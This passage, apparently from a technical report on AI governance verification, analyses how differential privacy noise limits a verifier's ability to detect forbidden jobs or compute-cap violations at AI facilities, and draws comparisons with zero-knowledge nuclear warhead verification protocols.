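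When each record is a yes or a no, a verifier can use the most powerful private test, which makes the probability of a flag rise as quickly with the count as the privacy constraints allow. Awan and Slavković (2019), in *Differentially Private Inference for Binomial Data*, found this test by searching over all private tests of such data instead of starting from a particular kind of noise. The developer adds whole-number noise to the count, with probabilities that fall by a factor of e^ε with each step away from zero, plus a random fraction between −½ and ½. The verifier then compares the result with a threshold, which for the facility is 3.90 at ε = 1 and α = 1 percent.

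Ordinary Laplace noise, with a threshold of 3.91, does almost as well:

| Forbidden jobs | Simple limit on detection | Step-by-step limit | Detection with Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Detection rises steeply. Two forbidden jobs are nearly invisible, and seven are hard to miss.

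For Laplace noise there is a short formula for the smallest detectable violation. To keep false alarms at α, the verifier sets the threshold ln(1/(2α)) noise scales above the compliant count. To keep misses at β, the true count has to lie another ln(1/(2β)) scales above the threshold. Since the scale is 1/ε,

k ≥ ln(1/(4αβ)) / ε,

as long as α and β are both below one half. With α at 1 percent and β at 5 percent, kε has to be at least 6.2. Halving ε doubles the number of jobs, while cutting the false alarm rate tenfold adds only 2.3/ε jobs.

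The next table gives the smallest whole number of forbidden jobs at three privacy levels, with α fixed at 1 percent. The last column uses the lower detection probability, just over 10 percent, from the earlier deterrence example.

| ε | 95% detection, simple limit | 95% detection, step-by-step limit | 95% detection, Laplace noise | More than 10% detection, Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 jobs | 63 jobs | 63 jobs | 24 jobs |
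| 1 | 5 jobs | 7 jobs | 7 jobs | 3 jobs |
| 5 | 1 job | 1 job | 2 jobs | 1 job |

At ε = 0.1, a protection level that most developers would presumably welcome, a violation must include at least 63 forbidden jobs, or 0.63 percent of the month's work, for the verifier to catch it. The threshold would still be 63 if the facility ran a million jobs. At ε = 5, the verifier can catch a single forbidden job with the noise that Awan and Slavković recommend, but an observer who started from even odds about that job's status could also become 99.3 percent confident of it.

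Laplace noise comes close to the limit because, as Dong and colleagues show, the step-by-step limit converges to the trade-off function for Laplace noise as ε shrinks and kε stays fixed. The two curves are already close for small groups, differing by less than 0.005 for four records with a combined kε of 1. A developer and a verifier who agree on a small ε therefore gain little from searching for a better noise distribution for a single count.

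So far, a compliant facility has had a count of zero. If the agreement excuses up to 100 marked jobs a month as technical faults, the verifier also has to keep the false alarm rate low for a facility with exactly 100, so only the excess over 100 counts towards k. In general, k is the smallest number of records that would have to change to make the facility compliant.

A verifier may want to promise that noise will never lead to a false accusation. With δ = 0, a verifier that keeps this promise can never flag a violation of any size, because e^(kε) × α is zero when α is zero. A small positive δ lets the verifier keep the promise and still catch violations, since Awan and Slavković's noise can then have a maximum size. At ε = 1 and δ of one in a million, a verifier could set the threshold at that maximum, never flag a compliant facility, and still catch 16 forbidden jobs about 96 percent of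 the time. Raising the detectable violation from seven jobs to 16 might be reasonable if one false accusation could wreck the agreement.

### The same limit with Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise leads to a simpler formula. The verifier sets the threshold z standard deviations above the compliant count, where z is 2.33 for a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Each forbidden job raises the release by μ standard deviations, so

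detection probability = Φ(kμ − z).

A 95 percent chance of detection requires kμ to be at least 3.97, which means at least eight forbidden jobs at μ = 0.5, four at μ = 1, and two at μ = 3.

Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline, and μ = 3 basically non-private, because at μ = 3 an attacker can hold both error rates at about 7 percent. A verifier wants a violation spanning k jobs to be easy to detect, with kμ near 4. If the developer accepts a μ between 0.5 and 1 for each job, the violation must span four to eight jobs to reach that level.

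Gaussian noise at μ = 1 protects each job less than Laplace noise at ε = 1, so it isn't better just because the verifier needs four jobs instead of seven. The verifier catches a single forbidden job 9.2 percent of the time with the Gaussian noise, compared with 2.7 percent with the Laplace noise. Lowering μ to 0.40 brings the Gaussian rate down to 2.7 percent, and the verifier then needs ten jobs. If the developer instead insists on ε = 1 with δ at one in a million, μ has to be about 0.24, and the verifier needs 17 jobs.

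### A compute cap hidden within a factor of two

Suppose an agreement caps a facility's total training compute, and the two sides decide that any two totals within a factor of two should be hard to tell apart. Doubling the total always adds ln 2, or 0.69, to its logarithm, so the log-Laplace mechanism needs a noise scale of (ln 2)/ε.

Each doubling now counts as one forbidden job did before. With the same error rates, the overshoot must be at least 6.2/ε doublings. At ε = 1, that is 2^6.2, or about 74 times the cap.

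| ε | 95% of releases lie within this factor of the true total | Verifier flags releases above | Smallest true total with 95% detection | Most an observer starting from even odds can believe about two totals a factor of two apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 15 times the cap | 74 times the cap | 73% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.9 times the cap | 8.6 times the cap | 88% |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.0 times the cap | 2.9 times the cap | 98% |

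The noise hides more than the phrase "within a factor of two" suggests. To make a total and its double hard to distinguish at ε = 1, the noise must be so large that one release in twenty is wrong by more than a factor of eight. Other noise distributions can't do much better, because the step-by-step limit applies to any mechanism with this guarantee. Under that limit, the verifier has at most a 93.9 percent chance of catching an overshoot of 64 times or less.

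The hypothetical facility's 10,000 chips can perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations in a month. If the cap were 10^25 operations, a developer that trained on every chip all month would use only 2.6 times the cap. At ε = 1, the verifier would catch this violation about 4 percent of the time. The verifier would probably learn more about the facility's possible violations from a public estimate of its chip count than from the release.

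At ε = 4, the verifier would catch the same violation about 90 percent of the time. But this would reveal most of what the developer wants to hide, since an observer who thinks a total and its double equally likely can become 98 percent sure of one of them. The parties could instead protect the total only to within 10 percent, in which case Laplace noise at ε = 1 lets the verifier catch an overshoot of 1.8 times the cap. This still conceals small monthly changes, though it would not conceal a doubling of the developer's training effort for long.

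The Gaussian version works the same way. Webb and colleagues note that distinguishing two values m steps apart on the chosen scale is at least as hard as distinguishing two bell curves whose centres lie mμ standard deviations apart. With one step per doubling, the true value must be at least 3.97/μ doublings above the cap for the verifier to catch the violation. At μ = 1, that is about 16 times the cap.

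The choice of scale can matter far more than the choice of noise. On the square-root scale that Webb and colleagues prefer for businesses, with γ = 0.5 and μ = 1, the verifier could catch an excess of about 10,700 chip-hours (0.15 percent) over a cap of 7.2 million.

### When the violation is as small as the secret

In all these calculations, k counts protected units, which may differ from the units the rule applies to. Suppose 500 of the month's jobs are forbidden. If the guarantee protects single jobs at ε = 1, the verifier will almost certainly notice. If it protects whole customers and one customer ran all 500, then k is 1, and the verifier will catch the violation at most 2.7 percent of the time.

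No choice of statistic or noise can fix this, because the guarantee hides whether that customer's jobs broke the rule. The same conflict arises when a forbidden training run counts as a single protected job, or when a compute overrun is smaller than the range the parties agreed to hide. The parties then have to protect a smaller unit, accept a larger ε, or use another inspection method for violations of that size.

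The conflict eases when a violation spans many protected units, but the verifier still has to request the right statistic. Suppose the guarantee protects customers, the agreement allows each customer at most 100 jobs a month, and 300 customers each run one forbidden job. With k = 300, the limit allows near-certain detection. But one customer can change the number of forbidden jobs by up to 100, so at ε = 1 the noise on that number has a scale of 100, and the verifier catches the violation only 20 percent of the time. The number of customers with at least one forbidden job has a sensitivity of 1, so at the same ε the noise would have a scale of only 1 and the violation would be obvious.

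A developer that knows the rules would concentrate its forbidden work among fewer customers. It could run the same 300 forbidden jobs as 100 for each of three customers. Then k is 3, and at ε = 1 the verifier has at most a 20 percent chance of catching it, whatever statistic it uses. The verifier should therefore judge a proposed guarantee by the most harm a cheat could concentrate in a few protected units.

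For a rule against large training runs, the protected unit must therefore be much smaller than the run. If the guarantee protects pieces of 72,000 chip-hours, as in the earlier example of splitting large records, a noised count of forbidden pieces would reveal a ten-piece run more than 99 percent of the time at ε = 1, with false alarms still at 1 percent. A developer can accept this only if its most important secrets each fit inside a few pieces.

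## Choosing the test: sample sizes, thresholds and noised verdicts

The figure of seven forbidden jobs at ε = 1 is based on screening that never makes a mistake. Real screening will sometimes mark a compliant job as rule-breaking, so even a compliant facility will have a count above zero that varies from month to month.

Suppose screening wrongly marks 1 percent of compliant jobs, each independently of the others, and marks every forbidden job. A compliant facility that runs 10,000 jobs a month averages 100 marks, with a standard deviation of about 10. The table shows how many forbidden jobs a month must include for the verifier to catch them 95 percent of the time, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. These figures, like the others for the hypothetical facility, are new calculations.

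| Laplace noise | Perfect screening | Screening that wrongly marks 1% of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 job | 41 jobs |
| ε = 1 | 7 jobs | 41 jobs |
| ε = 0.1 | 63 jobs | 73 jobs |

At ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of only 1.4 jobs, so it adds little to the variation the mistaken marks already cause. Better screening would help the verifier more than weaker privacy would. Halving the screening error rate to 0.5 percent would cut the 41 jobs to about 30.

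Assuming that screening errors are independent overstates how well the verifier can detect violations. If the facility runs its jobs in batches of 25 near-identical ones, and screening misjudges a whole batch at a time, a compliant month still averages 100 marks, but the standard deviation is five times as large. Even without privacy noise, the verifier would then have to raise its flagging threshold from 125 marks to 250.

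### How many jobs a test needs

The same problem can be turned around to ask how many jobs the verifier must see to tell two rates apart. Suppose screening marks 1 percent of jobs at a compliant facility and 2 percent at a facility where about one job in a hundred is forbidden. For a false alarm rate α and a miss rate β, the usual approximation without noise is

n ≈ [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

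where p₀ is 0.01, p₁ is 0.02, and z_α and z_β are the points that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α and β. With α at 1 percent and β at 5 percent, this gives about 2,130 jobs. The approximation is slightly too low because counts of rare events have a longer upper tail than the normal curve. The binomial distribution, which describes such counts exactly, requires about 2,200 jobs, with a flag at 34 marks or more.

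| Laplace noise on the count | Jobs needed | Time at 10,000 jobs a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,200 | 1 week |
| ε = 1 | 2,350 | 1 week |
| ε = 0.1 | 7,300 | 3 weeks |
| ε = 0.01 | 63,000 | 6 months |

Canonne and colleagues explain this pattern. They ask how many independent records a private test needs to tell whether the records came from a distribution P or a distribution Q, and they count a test as reliable if its false alarm and miss rates add up to at most one third. For yes-or-no records, the answer is proportional to

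1/H² + 1/(ε × TV),

up to a constant factor. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event, here 0.01. H² is the squared Hellinger distance, half the sum of (√P(x) − √Q(x))² over the possible records x, here 0.00087. The first term is the cost of sampling error and the second is the cost of privacy.

In the example, the formula gives 1,150 + 100/ε jobs. Privacy adds few jobs as long as the second term is much smaller than the first, as it is at ε = 1. The two terms are about equal at ε = 0.1, and at ε = 0.01 the second is almost nine times the first. The table's figures are higher because they use error rates of 1 and 5 percent, which are much stricter than the formula's one third. At the stricter rates, noise alone requires 6.2/ε extra marks, as it did with perfect screening, and the verifier needs 620/ε jobs to accumulate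 that many.

*Instance-Optimal Differentially Private Estimation* (McMillan, Smith and Ullman, 2022) shows that when estimating a single unknown quantity, such as a rate, privacy noise dominates the error below an ε of around 1/√n. Above that level, privacy doesn't increase the error's order of magnitude. The threshold is 0.01 for 10,000 jobs, but this is only a rough guide because constants matter in practice. With the same number of jobs and a 1 percent marking rate, the noise matches the sampling error at an ε of about 0.14.

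McMillan and colleagues also point out that the total variation distance between two rates depends only on the gap between them, while the Hellinger distance also depends on how close they are to zero. Without noise, the verifier needs about 39,000 jobs to tell a rate of 50 percent from 51 percent, but only 2,200 to tell 1 percent from 2 percent. Rare events lose this advantage once the noise dominates, so an agreement with a very small ε gives up much of the benefit of choosing a statistic that is close to zero at compliant facilities.

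All these figures assume the developer adds noise once, to the total. If it added noise to each job's mark separately, the number of jobs needed would grow with 1/(ε² × TV²), according to both papers. At ε = 1, the verifier would need about 147,000 jobs, or more than a year of records, compared with a week of records for one noised total.

### The clamped likelihood-ratio test

Records often contain more than a yes or a no. For example, screening might give each job a suspicion score. The best test without privacy adds up the log-likelihood ratio log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all the records, where P now describes a violating facility and Q a compliant one. A record that is twice as likely under P adds 0.69, and a record that is equally likely under both adds nothing. But a single record that is far more likely under P can add a huge amount, so the sum may have no finite sensitivity.

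Canonne and colleagues solve this by clipping each record's contribution, which they call clamping:

1. For each record, compute log(P(x)/Q(x)).
2. Replace any value above ε with ε, and any value below −ε′ with −ε′. The lower limit ε′ lies between 0 and ε, and is set so that clamping removes the same amount of probability from P as from Q.
3. Add up the clamped values.
4. Add Laplace noise with a scale of 2.
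5. Decide for P if the result is above zero, and for Q otherwise.

Replacing one record changes the sum by at most ε + ε′, which is no more than 2ε. Laplace noise with a scale of 2 therefore gives ε-differential privacy. The verifier can move the cut-off in the last step away from zero if it prefers fewer false alarms to fewer misses.

For any P and Q, this test provably needs at most a constant factor more records than the best private test. If ε is at least as large as the largest log-likelihood ratio of any record, nothing is clamped and privacy increases the number of records needed by at most a constant factor. In the example of 1 and 2 percent, ε reaches that threshold at 0.69.

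The constant can still matter to a verifier. In the example at ε = 0.1, clamping reduces a marked job's contribution to the sum from 0.69 to 0.1, and an unmarked job contributes −0.001. Noise with a scale of 2 on this sum is equivalent to noise with a scale of about 20 on the count of marks, twice what the guarantee requires. For yes-or-no records, the noised count that Awan and Slavković proved to be most powerful is the better choice. According to an earlier result that Canonne and colleagues cite, no single test can be most powerful for all records with three or more possible values.

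Clamping discards evidence from blatant violations, just as clipping a total does. At ε = 1, a job that is a thousand times as likely at a violating facility as at a compliant one adds only 1 to the sum, instead of the 6.9 it would add without clamping.

The best statistic can also change with ε. In one of their examples, adapted here to a facility, jobs at a compliant facility split evenly between two ordinary types. At a violating facility, 0.2 percent of jobs carry an unmistakable sign of cheating, and the ordinary types shift slightly, to 50.9 and 48.9 percent. The verifier can count only the unmistakable signs, which takes around 1,000/ε jobs, or count them together with the type that became more common, which takes around 10,000 + 100/ε. Ignoring constant factors, the first count needs about a tenth as many jobs as the second at ε = 1, but five times as many at ε = 0.01. The two sides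 should therefore settle ε before they choose the statistic.

The likelihood ratio requires knowing both distributions, but a verifier may have no good model of what a violating facility's records look like. A more general method, subsample-and-aggregate, splits the records into groups, runs an ordinary test on each group, and adds noise to the count of groups that gave each answer. Changing one record changes at most one group's answer. *Privately Estimating Monotone Statistics in Polynomial Time* (2026) reports that this method needs at least 1/ε times as many records as a test without noise, and that the known testing methods that avoid this increase rely on detailed information about the distributions. At ε = 0.1, subsample-and-aggregate needs at least ten times as many records, whereas the noised count needs a little over three times as many.

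### Measured losses

Gaboardi, Lim and colleagues (2016), in *Differentially Private Chi-Squared Hypothesis Testing*, measured the cost of noise for a standard family of tests. A chi-squared test compares the number of records in each category with the number expected. A verifier could use one to check whether a facility's mix of jobs matches the mix the developer declared. The statistic is

Q² = Σ (Xᵢ − n pᵢ)² / (n pᵢ),

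where Xᵢ is the count in category i and pᵢ is that category's expected share.

Simulations at ε = 0.1 tested whether two yes-or-no features of a record were independent when they actually had a small covariance of 0.01. With Laplace noise, the private test needed fewer than 3,000 extra records to match the ordinary test's power, meaning its probability of detecting a real dependence. The ordinary test needs about 4,900 records for 80 percent power by the standard formula, so the increase at that level is at most about 60 percent. The researchers had expected the sample size to grow tenfold, and they attribute the better result to sampling error that outweighed the noise. Gaussian noise reduced power more than Laplace noise did. With only 100 records, none of the private tests rejected independence in 1,000 trials, because the method does not reject when its estimated counts are too small.

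Using the wrong threshold caused more serious losses. In one experiment, 10,000 records fell into 100 equally likely categories, exactly as declared. The textbook threshold for Q² was 123. But the formula squares the noise in each count, so positive and negative noise can't cancel out, and the noise alone raises Q² to about 5,900 on average. The textbook test rejected the true mix in all 10,000 trials. With a threshold of 7,339, which accounts for the noise, the test rejected it in about 5 percent of trials, as intended. With a million records, the textbook test still rejected the true mix about 95 percent of the time.

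The error has a smaller effect with a plain count, but it is easy to make. In the hypothetical facility with 1 percent screening errors, a verifier who receives exact counts can flag at 125 marks and keep false alarms just under 1 percent. Applying the same limit to counts noised at ε = 0.1 would raise the false alarm rate to about 7 percent. An agreement that specifies a threshold therefore also has to specify the noise.

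Awan and Slavković found a similar problem when they compared their test with an older one that treats the noised count as normally distributed. At ε = 1, the older test lost only a little power. But with 30 records and a target false alarm rate of 5 percent, its actual rate exceeded the target when the true proportion was low, as the proportion of violations normally would be.

*Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise with μ of 1 or more has almost no effect on a test's power for samples of 15, 100 and 500, at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. This is plausible for 500 records, where the standard deviation of the average is 0.002 from the noise and 0.011 from measurement error. The claim looks too strong for 15 records, where both are about 0.07.

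### Noise on the number or on the verdict

The developer may prefer to release only "pass" or "fail". One way to do this privately is randomised response. The facility computes the correct verdict from the exact records and then reverses it with probability

1 / (1 + e^ε).

The correct verdict is then e^ε times as likely as the wrong one, which is the largest ratio the guarantee allows. At ε = 1, the facility reverses 27 percent of its verdicts. Reducing this to 1 percent requires ε = 4.6, but an observer who started from even odds about one decisive job could then become 99 percent confident.

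The alternative is to add noise to the count first and compare the result with the threshold afterwards. Suppose an agreement allows up to 100 marked jobs a month, and the verifier fails any facility whose noised count is above 100.5. At ε = 1, the two methods give the wrong verdict this often:

| True count | Correct verdict | Wrong after noise on the count | Wrong after noise on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
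| 90 | Pass | under 0.01% | 27% |
| 95 | Pass | 0.2% | 27% |
| 100 | Pass | 30% | 27% |
| 101 | Fail | 30% | 27% |
| 105 | Fail | 0.6% | 27% |
| 110 | Fail | under 0.01% | 27% |

Randomised response is slightly better at counts of 100 and 101, where a single job decides the verdict. At every other count, its noise protects hardly any information, because no single job could change the verdict. Yet even at a count of 90 or 110, the facility still reverses 27 percent of its verdicts, and a facility with 5,000 forbidden jobs would pass about one month in four.

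Randomised response makes sense when the secret is a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether one particular job ran an unapproved model. For a verdict based on many jobs, adding noise to the count is much better. The developer can still keep the noised count inside the facility and release only the verdict, which has the same privacy guarantee and error rates.

A verifier that sees only the verdict, not the noised count, loses information about how strong the evidence is. With Awan and Slavković's method, it could use the noised count to compute an exact p-value, the probability that a compliant facility would produce a result at least that high. If the hypothetical facility released a count of 131 at ε = 0.1, with 1 percent screening errors, the p-value would be about 4 percent. That is too weak for an accusation at the 1 percent level, but a verifier might reasonably watch the facility more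 closely.

Adding noise to the p-value itself works badly. Gaboardi and colleagues report that when earlier researchers tried this on genetic data, their test did little better than a random one. A likely reason is that the decision depends on differences of a few hundredths near zero, which even modest noise overwhelms.

### Where to put the threshold

With a strict threshold the verifier flags more compliant developers, and with a lenient one it leaves a margin in which a violator can operate. The next table shows this tradeoff for the hypothetical facility at ε = 1, with 1 percent screening errors. The fourth column uses the 10 percent detection probability from the earlier deterrence example.

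| False alarm rate | Flag above | Average time between false alarms | Forbidden jobs a month with under 10% risk of a flag | Forbidden jobs for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 113 | 10 months | none | 30 |
| 1% | 124 | 8 years | 11 | 41 |
| 0.1% | 132 | 83 years | 19 | 50 |

The lenient threshold cuts false alarms from one every ten months to one every 83 years, and raises the number of forbidden jobs needed for reliable detection only from 30 to 50. It is clearly better if the harm comes from hundreds of jobs. It is worse if a dozen jobs are enough to do damage, because a developer could run that many every month with little risk of any one inspection detecting them.

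These thresholds depend on knowing the screening error rate. If the real rate is 1.25 percent and the parties assumed 1 percent, the verifier would flag a compliant facility in about half of all months. If the real rate is 0.75 percent, the developer could run about 25 forbidden jobs before its count reached the level the verifier expects. A developer therefore has a reason to exaggerate how often screening makes mistakes. Cankaya wants the parties to test the whole system before deployment to find out what false positives it typically produces and why, and they could use the results to set the assumed rate. The verifier would have to be able to repeat those tests, since a developer could make its compliant jobs look suspicious during them.

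### False alarms and deterrence

Frequent false alarms can weaken deterrence even if the verifier catches most violations. Suppose the verifier punishes every flag. A developer that complies still risks punishment with probability α, so by cheating it only raises its risk from α to 1 − β. Cheating is then unprofitable when

(1 − β − α) × loss if flagged > gain from cheating.

In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, a false alarm rate of 10 percent raises the detection probability needed for deterrence from 10 to 20 percent.

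By this formula, even randomised response at ε = 1 would deter cheating, because it flags violators 73 percent of the time and compliant developers 27 percent. But punishing every flag only works if false alarms are very rare. Here, a compliant developer would be punished about three times a year, and no state would join an agreement on those terms.

The verifier may also stop believing the flags. Suppose one month in a hundred involves a violation so large that the verifier always catches it. With a false alarm rate of 10 percent, only about 9 percent of flags would be genuine, so a caught violator who blamed the noise would sound credible. With a rate of 1 percent, about half would be genuine, and with 0.1 percent, about 91 percent.

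Cankaya proposes that a flag should start an investigation instead of leading directly to punishment. The two sides would agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that would reliably show whether technical error or malice caused the anomaly. The paper cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. Cankaya doesn't specify the steps, and calls for lessons from the verification of rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

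If investigators almost never blame a compliant developer, the false alarm rate has little effect on deterrence. Deterrence then depends mainly on the probability of a flag multiplied by the probability that investigators then prove the violation. If they succeed 80 percent of the time, the state in the example is deterred once the probability of a flag exceeds 12.5 percent. The verifier can therefore use a strict threshold, because a false alarm leads to an investigation rather than a sanction.

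Investigators could also use the noised data to decide where to look. Canonne and colleagues extend their test to change-point detection, which estimates when a stream of records switched from one distribution to another. With 90 percent probability, the estimate is off by at most a constant multiple of the number of records the test needs. In the earlier example, this could narrow the start of a violation to a period of weeks at ε = 0.1. That is crude, but it might let investigators avoid reopening a whole year of records.

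The investigations also reduce the developer's privacy, because every follow-up figure uses up more of the privacy budget and the later steps may expose records without noise. A compliant developer would lose this privacy after every false alarm. A verifier that wanted to steal the developer's secrets would push for a strict threshold because false alarms lead to further disclosure. The developer therefore has good reason to negotiate the threshold and the investigation procedure together, with a limit on how much each step can reveal.

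## Guarantees that protect only compliant developers

Ordinary differential privacy protects a forbidden job as much as a lawful one. The noise therefore has to obscure the difference the verifier is looking for, which is why a single forbidden job was so hard to catch at ε = 1. A compliant developer gains little from the protection of forbidden jobs, because it has none.

### Breaking the chain of neighbours

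An agreement could instead require only that all compliant facilities look alike. The inequality that defines differential privacy would then apply to every pair of compliant datasets, however many records they differ in. Noncompliant datasets would get no guarantee.

The limit on detection arose because each forbidden job added to the dataset could multiply the probability of a flag by at most e^ε. The compliant-only guarantee removes this bound for the job that takes a developer from compliance to violation. If the agreement tolerates 100 marked jobs a month, the probability of a flag can rise from 0 at 100 jobs to 1 at 101.

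The facility can therefore release an exact verdict of "pass" for up to 100 marks or "fail" for more. Every compliant month produces the same "pass", so the guarantee holds with ε and δ both at zero. With ordinary noise added to the count at ε = 1, the verdict was wrong 30 percent of the time when the true count was 100 or 101.

The gain is largest when the rule and the secret concern the same number. When total compute was hidden within a factor of two at ε = 1, the verifier could not reliably catch an overshoot until it reached 74 times the cap. An exact verdict makes all totals below the cap indistinguishable, however far apart they are, and lets the verifier catch any overshoot that the facility's meter can measure. Suppose the meter's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 percent of the cap. This example, like the other figures for AI facilities, is a new calculation.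 If the verifier flags readings more than 2.33 percent above the cap, it flags a developer exactly at the cap 1 percent of the time and catches a total 4 percent above the cap 95 percent of the time.

The same meter gives compliant developers less protection when they are close to the cap. A developer at 95 percent of the cap would almost never trigger a flag, while one at the cap would trigger one about once in eight years of monthly inspections. If an investigation then cleared the flagged developer, the verifier could be almost certain that the developer's total had been within 2 percent of the cap. That is far more than the developer agreed to reveal. The formal guarantee therefore holds only with a δ of 0.01, which is much too large by the usual standards. The developer could avoid this by staying 5 percent below the cap, but some of its permitted computing would go unused.

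Measurement error also makes a total slightly above the cap produce nearly the same readings as one slightly below it, so the verifier can't tell them apart even though no privacy rule prevents it from doing so.

### The warhead protocol

The most developed guarantee of this type comes from nuclear arms control. Before a state (the host) dismantles a warhead under a treaty, an inspector has to confirm that the warhead is genuine without the host revealing its design. Most earlier proposals relied on an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead and shows only a green or red light. The host has to trust that the device doesn't leak the measurements, and the inspector has to trust that the host hasn't rigged it.

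Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012), in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explain their alternative with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, pouring the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of a pair. Bob counts the marbles in nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob checks that the two totals match. If the bags differed, Alice could pass only if she had prepared a mismatched pair to make up the difference and Bob happened to leave that pair uncounted, a one in ten chance.

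In the warhead protocol, the marbles become bubbles. Neutrons passing through a bubble detector leave visible bubbles, so the detector needs no electronics that someone could tamper with. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2013), in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, describe the procedure:

1. The parties select the warheads to inspect and a reference warhead, which the inspector picks at random from a deployment site. All of them go into sealed containers.
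2. The parties agree on a number, N_max, the most bubbles a detector would record with nothing in the neutron beam.
3. The inspector announces how to orient the containers and where to place the detectors.
4. The host, which knows the design, works out how many bubbles, N_exp, each detector should gain behind a genuine warhead.
5. The host secretly preloads pairs of detectors with an average of N_max − N_exp bubbles each.
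6. The inspector chooses which detector of each pair to use on the reference warhead and which on the test item.
7. A neutron source irradiates both. If the test item is genuine, every detector ends with N_max bubbles on average.

The host gains nothing by preloading a detector to suit a fake, because it can't know where the inspector will put that detector.

Bubble counts vary by chance and follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The host must make the preload count vary in the same way. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so the total has a mean of N_max and a standard deviation of √N_max, however many bubbles came from the warhead. An exact preload would reveal information about the design through the noise. If N_max were 5,000 and a warhead added 1,000 bubbles to an exact preload of 4,000, the standard deviation would be 32 instead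 of 71, and an inspector could work out the 1,000 from the scatter of repeated measurements.

*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) uses an N_max of 5,000 in its main simulations, which makes the noise about 1.4 percent. Raising N_max to 10,000 would lower the noise to 1 percent without reducing the host's secrecy, because the expected answer is public. With ordinary differential privacy, lowering the noise always weakens the protection.

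A fake doesn't bring the detectors to N_max. In a simulation with N_max at 1,000, Glaser and colleagues replaced the tungsten rings of a test object with lead ones and set a threshold that 5 percent of valid items would fail. The most effective simple test needed only 60 to 65 detectors to catch the fake more than 99 percent of the time. Experimental evidence is more limited. According to Physics World, a laboratory test used arrangements of 5-centimetre steel and aluminium cubes, not warheads, and Princeton University (2016) said the technique needed further development before any use in arms control.

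### Zero knowledge, and one fake among 25

*Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) defines two kinds of zero-knowledge proof. Let X be the secret, such as the radius of a plutonium sphere, and Y what the inspector observes. The proof is perfect zero-knowledge if Y has the same probability distribution for every X that satisfies the agreed property. It is statistical zero-knowledge if the distributions are statistically indistinguishable, even if not identical, which allows for small differences between objects made from the same blueprint. In the terms used above, the first is a compliant-only guarantee with ε and δ at zero, and the second roughly corresponds to a very small δ.

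Both definitions protect only a host that follows the protocol and makes a true claim. A trusted information barrier that shows a single green or red light also meets them, for the same reason as the exact verdict on 100 marked jobs. Philippe and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that both sides could trust such a barrier. In one of their designs, the inspector supplies the barrier. The host records the result, takes the device apart to look for hidden functions, and only then hands the result over. The sealed evaluation environment in Cankaya's AI proposal faces the same problem.

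In their example of a larger inspection, the host claims that 25 items are identical to a reference item. The host prepares 26 photographic negatives, and the inspector assigns them to the items at random. A genuine item with a matching negative leaves a flat grey image. If one item is a fake, the host avoids detection only by preparing one negative that matches it and having the inspector happen to assign that negative to the fake. The chance of this is 1 in 26, so the inspector catches the fake 96 percent of the time. A failed attempt also leaves a residual image that reveals something of the real design, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

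By the same arithmetic, two identical fakes would be caught 99.7 percent of the time. If all 25 items were identical fakes, they would escape detection only if the single genuine negative landed on the reference, so they would again be caught 96 percent of the time. But if the reference were a fake too, all 26 negatives would match and every item would pass.

### The objections from Sandia

A panel of specialists in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control examined the protocol at Sandia National Laboratories in September 2014. The panel saw no way to do without an independently authenticated reference warhead, according to *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015). Without one, every item in a matching set could be equivalent to an empty container. An AI verifier that checks whether every copy of a model matches an approved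 version has a similar problem, because someone must have tested the approved version properly.

The panel also objected to how long repeated measurements take. Cryptographic protocols reach near certainty by repeating a challenge many times, which takes a computer seconds. With two warheads, each round gives a cheat a 50 percent chance of escaping, so five rounds reduce that to 3 percent. A single warhead measurement could take tens of minutes to hours, and the panel thought it inconceivable to make many more than tens of measurements per object. At an AI facility, comparing hashes is quick, but re-running logged work takes computing time, so the verifier would be similarly reluctant to repeat it.

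A more serious objection is that any result other than a flat one reveals part of the preload. If a warhead is slightly out of position, its internal boundaries show up as edges in the image. Too small a neutron dose leaves part of the preload visible, and with no dose the inspector would see all of it. Errors too small to fail one inspection could still add up over many. The panel also expected inspectors to want proof that the equipment rejects fakes, but demonstrating a rejection would leak the preload too.

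Discarding the detectors' positions is part of the remedy. The panel suggested tipping all the detectors into a box and counting them in any order, so that the inspector might learn that something differed, but not where. Marleau and colleagues cautioned that even the spread of the counts might reveal something, but they still considered the inspector's last-minute choice a potentially valuable part of any verification system.

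### One-sided protection for individual records

Unlike a warhead, which is either genuine or not, a facility can run 9,999 lawful jobs and one forbidden one. A guarantee that covers only compliant facilities would then leave all 10,000 records unprotected, even if the forbidden job was an honest mistake.

One-sided differential privacy removes protection record by record. Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues (2017), in *One-sided Differential Privacy*, begin with a policy that labels each possible record as sensitive or non-sensitive. If D′ is the dataset D with one sensitive record replaced by any other record, the mechanism must satisfy

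Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

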